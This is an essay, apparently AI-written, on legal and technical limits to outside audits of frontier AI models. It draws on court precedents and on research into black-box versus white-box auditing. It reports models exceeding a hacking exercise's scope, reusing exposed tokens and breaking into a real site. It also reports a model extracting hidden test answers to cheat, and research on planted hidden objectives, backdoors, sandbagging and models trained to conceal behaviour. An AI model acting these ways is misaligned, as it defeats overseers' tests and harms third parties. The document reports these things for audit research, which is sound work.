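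In late November 2026, none of this was law. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override state AI laws by other means. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Republicans in Congress were again promoting language to block enforcement of those laws. In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can impliedly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, disputes that either the president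 or the commission has this power.

A state legislature can cut back its own law, and it may do so before anyone settles that question. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 act. Before any court ruled on the suits, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

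Congress may take less power from the states than the July bill would. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a longer draft that included third-party audits (DLA Piper, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that this draft would have overridden state laws only for a limited time, whereas section 9 has no end date. On November 19, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, when unpassed bills expire, so the sponsors will have to introduce a new version.

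A federal floor would mostly remove the need for a substitute, because states would lose only their weaker rules. But it might be hard to tell which rules are weaker. A state might give auditors the weights once every two years, while federal law gave them records and staff interviews every six months. Someone would have to decide which law was more protective, and the answer would depend on what the auditor was trying to find out.

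### What legislators and developers can take from *St. Cyr*

Without a constitutional clause behind it, premise 2 can't support a legal demand for AI access. It can still support the principle that if legislators remove or forbid a right of outside access, they should create another form of review that can answer the same questions, starting no later than the day the old right ends. Following this principle would take two small amendments to the FRONTIER Act, which would limit section 9 to developers required to have a federal audit and delay it until those audits begin.

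This principle would make bad audit laws only slightly harder to repeal. The replacement has to be adequate but need not be equivalent, so Congress could swap a clumsy state procedure for a cheaper federal one. Legislators could also repeal a kind of review they think is useless, but they would have to defend that view in public. The principle applies only where a law has already created a right, so it gives developers no reason to restrict voluntary access.

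For voluntary access, the useful part of *St. Cyr* is its requirement of a clear statement. If a developer must expressly state any limit on an auditor's agreed access, the audit report should also, by default, describe any limit that matters. Readers could then tell whether an auditor found nothing or wasn't allowed to look. The developer would have to reveal that it withheld something, but not the thing itself, so this should be compatible with most of its reasons for secrecy.

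The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this default. A licensed verifier would have to describe "any material limitation on scope, access, or information" in its report. The published version could omit sensitive details, but it would have to describe and justify the omissions. The rule for the annual compliance audit is weaker, because the report would describe only the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. Readers wouldn't learn from that what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

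The federal government doesn't follow this default in its own reviews. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 1 the administration had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, and that smaller and open-source developers had mostly not been allowed to see it. The public has no way to know whether the government's reviewers have agreed to work without the weights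 or a company's internal test results.

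## What developers withhold from auditors and why

As far as the public record shows, developers of closed models had never given outside auditors the weights or the full training data. "Remove" is therefore mostly the wrong word in premise 3 of the argument, which is that developers remove outside review when they withhold weights or internal access. Auditors did have access to some models before release, and in September 2026 the British government's testers reportedly lost that access for a few weeks after a request from the White House. That same month, several companies promised auditors much more access, and two of them then argued with auditors about who would decide what to publish.

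### What auditors received before September 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms for outside testers. By default, testers got models and information that OpenAI meant to make public or that were ready for release. They got more when a test required it, such as a "helpful-only" model, which answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, testers received early checkpoints (versions of the model saved before its release) and selected results from OpenAI's own tests. Several could also read the model's written reasoning, which helped them spot when it was deliberately underperforming.

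This list doesn't include weights. OpenAI published the weights of one family of models, gpt-oss. To find out whether a malicious user could fine-tune them into a dangerous tool for biology or hacking, it ran the experiment itself, asked outsiders to review the methods and results, and changed its procedure in response to their comments. It relied on reviewers because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure to repeat the work. An auditor who had a large model's weights might therefore still lack the computing power to use them properly.

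The list doesn't include training data either. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. OpenAI said only that the data for its o3 and o4-mini models came from the public internet, partner organisations, users and human trainers. The score measures public disclosure, so an auditor bound to secrecy might have learned more. But nothing in OpenAI's account of its testing suggests that auditors could search the data.

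The checkpoints were early only relative to the release date. An auditor who first sees a model a few weeks before launch can't easily tell when a bad behavior appeared during training, or whether the developer removed it or only trained the model to hide it.

Auditors also needed permission to publish. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, a tester could publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approved it in writing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such checks, so it did not block everything. But an auditor bound by those terms would have needed OpenAI's consent even to reveal what the contract stopped it from seeing.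 A clear-statement rule like the one in *St. Cyr* would reverse that default.

### Testing windows measured in days

Time is the easiest of these limits to measure. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects published figures for how long outsiders had with each model. Miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checked the results, so individual entries could contain errors. The list also leaves out every model whose testing time nobody disclosed.

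| Model and release date | Auditor | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
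| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received it four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks.

These figures don't show that auditors generally lost time. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models did shrink, from about a week to three working days, but three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and no public promise entitled the institute to more. Some work also continued between launches. The institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, in what OpenAI described as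 an ongoing collaboration not tied to any one release.

Even with access, an auditor may have too little time to test a model properly. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later, for a launch on February 5. According to Anthropic's safety report, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. The appeals courts that upheld the 30-day deadline for immigration petitions asked whether people had a reasonable opportunity to be heard. By that standard, a week may be enough to rerun existing tests, but it won't be enough to develop new ones.

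### OpenAI's review of outside testing in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, two outside tests went wrong, which gave developers a reason to be more careful about access. OpenAI (2026) described both on August 4.

The UK AI Security Institute gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests, to measure what the models could do. It also let them use the live internet to download tools, but did not clearly tell them which uses were allowed. The institute later counted 19 events in which models had gone beyond the exercise, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the two, it reused an access token that another company's model had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff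 contained the activity within about an hour.

The private testing company Irregular meant to keep its exercise offline, but it misconfigured the test environment. Its fictional target happened to share a name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found there.

OpenAI responded by promising to review its approach to outside testing over the following weeks, including how it identifies risky tests, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review could have led OpenAI to refuse such requests later, and a model with lowered safeguards is often what an auditor most needs. But OpenAI announced no new restrictions and named no auditor that had lost access, and the UK institute and Irregular had stopped the affected tests themselves.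 The events of August 2026 are therefore not an example of OpenAI taking access away from auditors.

### The White House request about British testers

The following month, a government caused the clearest loss. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute had typically tested new models before release. By Kelly's count, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

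The administration's stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a sensible worry about a model that is good at finding security holes. It is less convincing once the model is on sale, unless officials were thinking of the versions without safeguards that testers often receive.

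"Stripped" is a fair description here. An established reviewer lost a kind of access it usually had because a government intervened. The replacement, testing by American authorities, did little for the British, who would have had to rely on another government to ask their questions and share the answers. However, the White House made a request, not an order, and the institute had no legal right to the models. The restriction was also short. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

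### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

Other auditors were gaining access while the British were losing it. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for new caution: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

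Under Amodei's promise, evaluators would get desks and badges, and they could publish their key findings, including "the access they received or didn't receive", without editorial control. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) contrasts this with their earlier "limited, precarious and often remote" access. Letting evaluators disclose gaps in access is close to the clear-statement default that OpenAI's 2025 contracts lacked.

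Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support for the plan within hours. OpenAI went further a few days later and said assessors should have "editorial independence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies had signed the White House Accord by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the year.

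Despite the promise about publication, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026). Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

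Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. If OpenAI's reply describes its current contracts, auditors have more freedom to publish than they did in November 2025, when the company required written approval before any publication.

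The two anonymous sources are weak evidence for exactly what each company demanded. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it kept approval rights over some evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with a general promise of no editorial control. The companies made a public promise and then tried to narrow it in private before most of the contracts existed, but they did not take away a freedom the auditors already had.

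Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation. Fortune's report of the original pledge was titled *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), but only a law or a long contract could make the access permanent.

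### The developers' reasons

The risk of theft is the best reason for withholding weights. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can fine-tune away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. Hackers working for a foreign government would look for the least secure place that holds the weights, and a small non-profit auditor may not be able to defend itself as well as a large company can. Theft would harm the public as well as the developer, because the thief could misuse a dangerous model, so sharing weights for an audit could increase the risk the audit was meant to reduce.

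This argument is strongest against giving auditors their own copies of the weights. It is weaker against letting them analyse the weights on the developer's premises or, if someone can make it secure, through the "de facto white-box" interface that Casper and colleagues describe.

Copying by rivals is a broader concern. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't publish. A training method could be worth more to a competitor than one model's weights, because it would also improve the competitor's next model. But the same facts can matter to safety. A rival can learn about a company's strategy from the size of a training run, which an auditor can also use to check whether the company has been training something it didn't disclose. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and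 redactions.

Embedded evaluators make the problem harder because there are so few qualified auditors that the same people could easily work inside Anthropic one year and OpenAI the next, and they would remember any training methods they had seen. The companies and evaluators have discussed having lab employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. But staff may be less frank in an interview if a colleague is watching, and barring simultaneous work would spread a small pool of auditors even more thinly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

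The August incidents also raise the concern that outsiders may not run dangerous tests safely. Irregular's mistake let a model break into a real company's website, so a developer could reasonably insist on checking an auditor's test environment before supplying a model without safeguards. This risk is a better argument for shared safety rules than for keeping auditors out, because developers have made similar mistakes. The Hugging Face breach began in OpenAI's own test environment, and Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic.

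These reasons do little to justify a three-day testing window. Giving an auditor three days instead of twenty slightly shortens the model's exposure, but the company is more likely to be in a hurry to launch. According to miclchen, Anthropic itself described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". The reasons also don't justify secrecy about what an auditor asked for and didn't get.

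### Trade secrets and government demands

If a law required developers to give auditors more access, they could raise constitutional objections. The main precedent on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. A federal statute let the agency use that data when considering competitors' products, and publish some of it.

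The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, the part of the Fifth Amendment that requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a trade secret loses its value to its owner once others can see or use it. Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After Congress changed the terms in 1978, Monsanto knew what would happen to new data and submitted it in exchange for permission to sell its products, so the Court found no taking of that data. The Court also declined to block the statute, because a company with a valid claim could seek compensation afterwards.

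This leaves Congress wide room to require audits if it sets the terms in advance. The Court narrowed *Monsanto* somewhat in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. It said that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could make growers give up their property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous pesticides. An AI developer would presumably argue that selling its product is likewise no special benefit, while a regulator would argue that the product is hazardous enough for *Monsanto* to apply.

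*Monsanto* is also a bigger obstacle to publication than to access. A developer's training methods remain secret if it shows them to an auditor who must keep them confidential. A law could therefore give auditors broad access but limit what they publish, which is roughly what the companies say they want. The difficult cases would arise when an auditor can't explain a danger without revealing the secret.

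### Inspecting business premises

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner but said the government could get a warrant without specific evidence of a violation, for example by showing that it had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

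Industries with a long history of close regulation are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard that dismantled cars, the Court allowed inspections without a warrant if the statute provides a "constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant". The statute must tell owners that inspections will happen and limit the inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search. The wording is close to that of *St. Cyr*, but the substitute in *Burger* protects the business facing inspection rather than the person who wants review.

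AI development probably doesn't fall within the exception for closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel guest registers, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels. Any other business must usually be able to contest an inspector's demand in front of a neutral decision-maker before it can be penalised for refusing. An audit law could meet that requirement fairly easily, but it probably couldn't let auditors make surprise visits on their own authority.

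Auditors can't use the Constitution to gain access, because a private developer is not a state actor. If a statute forced the developer to admit a private auditor, a court might treat the auditor as an arm of the government, as the Supreme Court did in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) with railways that tested their workers for drugs under federal rules. The developer might then have constitutional protection against the auditor. A voluntary audit avoids this problem because the developer has consented.

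### What habeas review doesn't put at risk

An audit can leave a developer worse off even if the model is perfectly safe, because a leak would do the same harm whatever the audit found. In a habeas case, the jailer has to justify the detention and sometimes produce the prisoner, but the court doesn't copy anything valuable and no competitor benefits from the hearing. If the detention is lawful, the government still has everything it started with.

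The nearest equivalent in habeas law to the information developers withhold is the secret intelligence at stake in *Boumediene*, which Justice Kennedy expected the trial court to protect while conducting its review. The same approach would suit AI audits, with developers relying on secure rooms and confidentiality duties instead of refusing access. It would be harder to carry out, though, because a court can often decide a case after reading a few sensitive documents, while an auditor may need to run thousands of experiments on the model the developer is trying to protect.

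An adequate substitute matters more for AI than it did in *St. Cyr*, because limiting access to a model also lowers the risk of theft. In the immigration cases, courts could treat less review simply as a loss to the detainee, justified by efficiency if at all. If lesser access to an AI model can answer the auditor's question equally well, it is the better choice for the public as well as the developer.

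## Whether lesser access can do the work of model weights

Premise 4, that the access developers offer is not equivalent to the access they withhold, is probably true. But under *Swain* a substitute can be adequate without being equivalent, so the issue is whether an auditor with less access can still answer the question. Researchers have tested this on models whose flaws they knew in advance. Auditors who could only query the model did about as well as auditors who could look inside it on some questions, but no better than chance on others.

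### Why black-box access might be insufficient

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because an auditor who can only send queries will probably miss rare failures. For example, someone might have trained a backdoor into a model so that it behaves badly only when a particular phrase appears. That model could pass a million tests that do not include the phrase.

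With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or to the model's activations would change the output, to choose attacks. Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box attacks are slower versions of this method. They also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on a model with public weights and then also worked on the closed models. This example supports both sides, because the attackers needed some model's weights but not those of the model they were attacking.

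Black-box tests can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who can query only the finished product may not be able to tell whether the model itself refuses a dangerous request or a separate filter blocks it.

Google had taken the opposite view in 2021. While lobbying over the EU AI Act, it said there "will always be better methods" of checking a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper mainly surveys techniques and doesn't compare auditors who had different access to the same model. They also concede that some black-box attacks are competitive, particularly against language models.

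### Trading access against queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. In their method, a researcher picks something an auditor might want to know and trains a small neural network, called a probe, to work it out from the information the auditor has. The researcher then retrains the probe with different combinations of access to the model's internals, number of queries, and probe size (a stand-in for computing power), and scores each combination.

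If two combinations of queries and internal access get the same score, an auditor could swap one for the other. Suppose that 1,000 queries without internal access scored the same as 50 queries with it. A developer that wanted to keep the internals private could offer the extra queries instead. But if no number of queries reached the same score, the developer could not make up for withholding the internals by offering more queries.

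At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final output. The next level adds the numerical score or word probabilities behind that output. Higher levels add activations from the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

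This is to be expected, because the gap is in the model's outputs, so an auditor who only has to measure it can mostly replace internal access with more queries. Explaining the gap is a different task. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning.

**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, the auditor asks about one input, and the developer may secretly return the model's answer to a different one. With a hiring tool, the auditor might ask about one applicant and get the result for a similar applicant whom the tool treated differently. The probe has to distinguish honest answers from swapped ones.

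Goyal and colleagues scored this task by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC isn't the percentage of answers the probe classifies correctly.

When the probe received only the model's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" does not show which applicant it belongs to. Averaged over all query numbers and probe sizes, the score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. With every layer, the average was roughly 0.69, so even the probes with the most access were often wrong. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

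The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the swapped answer came from an input on which the model was about equally confident. When Goyal and colleagues dropped that condition and used the most similar input with the opposite prediction, the auditor could detect swaps almost perfectly using only the score behind the prediction. An auditor might also catch a swap without internal access by asking the same question through an ordinary customer account, if the public product uses the same model. The experiment did not include this check.

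**Lies.** The third task used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to say whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The model, but not the probe, also received an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right.

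| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no hidden layers | About 0.73 |
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

The first figure follows from the gain of about 0.17 from the extra 2,900 transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Almost all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

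Three thousand transcripts would not be an equivalent substitute, because 0.90 is less than 0.92. But if sharing the layer carries a real risk, a developer could reasonably argue that the difference is too small to matter under an adequacy test. Its argument would be much weaker if it offered only 100 transcripts. The averages also hide differences between the models. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so an access rule based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

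A larger problem was that the probes trained by Goyal and colleagues did much worse on new kinds of lie. In one, the model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had announced a harmful purpose. In another, it gave a different answer to a multiple-choice question from the one it normally gave. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, it was about chance for the two lowest-scoring models, Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned signs of being told to lie that were absent when a model lied for other reasons.

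This result probably matters more than the comparison between 0.90 and 0.92, because a real auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for. It suggests that this sort of lie detection would be unreliable even if the developer shared every layer. An auditor denied the layers would then lose less than the figures for familiar lies suggest.

The highest level of access the study tested was activations from several layers. Goyal and colleagues leave weights and training data to future work, so the results can't show what an auditor would gain from fine-tuning the model or calculating gradients. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. Probe size is a narrow measure of computing power, because a real auditor might use that power to fine-tune the model or run thousands of automated conversations. The probes also worked from queries chosen beforehand, while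 a good auditor uses each answer to choose the next question. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as minimums, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

### Planted flaws in medical models

Queries alone worked very well in a test on medical models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some predicted a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis.

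The auditor was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which could query the medical models and run calculations but could not see inside them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the same medical model, which had the mildest of the reversed risk factors.

For two neural networks without planted flaws, Liu and Yang also let the auditor use the weights. The auditor's task included writing a formula that reproduced the network's predictions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formulas scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. In their earlier paper, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), AI auditors with a calculation tool did as well through queries as they did when they could see the weights. Those tests used simulated networks with up to 38,401 weights.

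These tests were much easier than auditing a chatbot. A medical model with 25 input variables has far fewer possible inputs than a chatbot, and the planted flaws were large. Each underestimated group, for example, contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so a search was likely to find it. The instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for. The comparison with weights covered only how well the auditor described two sound networks, so it can't show whether weights would help find a well-hidden flaw.

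The auditor also reported many minor problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small in the model, while 15% of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in it. A person would have to sort through the list but could check each item with further queries, so this doesn't require weights either.

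### Finding what a language model hides

Researchers study harder cases through auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden flaw into a model and other groups try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a language model they had trained to exploit errors in how its trainers scored it, and to conceal this tendency. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the tendency. Goyal and colleagues report that the successful teams had access to the weights and training data, and that the team limited to an API failed.

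This is fairly good evidence that black-box access can be inadequate for finding a concealed objective, but weak evidence about whether weights are needed. Only one team had to work through an API, and another team might have done better. The teams with the weights also had the training data, and reading it might have been enough to reveal what the model had learned. In that case, outside-the-box access made the difference rather than the weights.

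*AuditBench* is a larger successor to that game, with AI auditors in place of human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or steering users towards emotional attachment. They taught some versions the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it. They then trained all the versions not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version with different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

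The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and set its standing instructions. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Two other black-box tools also beat every white-box tool. One supplied the first words of the model's answer, and the other made the model write the user's side of the conversation.

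Making the model write as the user exposed a behaviour that no white-box tool helped to find. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When it had to invent a user, it tended to invent one who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test. For models with the weaker training against confession, the auditor then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on the other.

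White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by more than three percentage points for models with the stronger training. One tool adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the auditor's time.

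These results count against the idea that more access always makes an audit better, but a skilled person might still learn a lot from the weights. The auditor was a small AI model that often had useful evidence from a white-box tool but failed to interpret it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of tools may matter less as AI auditors improve. Planted behaviours may also differ from problems that arise by accident in ordinary training.

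The best tools in *AuditBench* required the auditor to write the beginning of the model's answer, or to send text without the usual markers that separate the user from the assistant. An ordinary chat window allows neither. A developer that offers only a chat interface can therefore accurately say that it gives black-box access while withholding the most useful black-box methods.

A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. They classified one model correctly at first, and two once they could train the models. Black-box detection failed on models that imitated weaker ones. Training was much better at restoring hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration from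 the same kind of task was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model. An auditor may therefore be able to measure what a model can do by fine-tuning it, even without knowing whether it was hiding anything. A developer could offer fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights.

### An evaluation with no robust measurement

More access would not have solved the main problem in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. It also supplied a setup guide, answers to a questionnaire, results from other tests and information about internal incidents. METR therefore had much more access than the public gets, but not the weights.

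METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. It exploited bugs in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts.

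| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Even with the weights, it wouldn't have known which row to use, and it would still have had too few long tasks that the model couldn't cheat on. A better set of tests would have helped more.

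METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this partly on long-term trends and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, which filled a gap left by testing. Using those scores was sensible, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on figures from the company under review.

The model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, which reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to catch worse problems. But a later model that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether this has happened, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". A copy of the weights wouldn't provide that access, since the question is partly about how the company trains and monitors its models.

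### Substitutes for handing over the weights

When a question requires internal access, a developer can often provide it without giving the auditor a copy of the weights. The main options are to have the auditor work on site, run the auditor's tests remotely, or use cryptography and special hardware to keep each side's secrets from the other.

An auditor can work with the weights under supervision on the developer's premises, in what Brundage and colleagues call a "clean room", an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In principle, an on-site auditor can run any white-box test, so this is the closest substitute for having the weights.

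On-site access can't give the public results that other researchers can repeat unless the developer lets those researchers in too. The auditor may also depend on the developer's computers and staff, and needs some way to confirm that the model provided on site is the one customers use. Casper and colleagues think confidentiality agreements like those for employees could reduce leaks, but doubt that developers could enforce them as effectively against outsiders without new legal rules.

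**Remote white-box tests.** A "de facto white-box" interface keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Under one proposal for such an interface, auditors would write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real model. This protects the weights well, but a mock model won't have the real one's flaws. An auditor who gets a surprising result may need several more rounds of testing to understand it.

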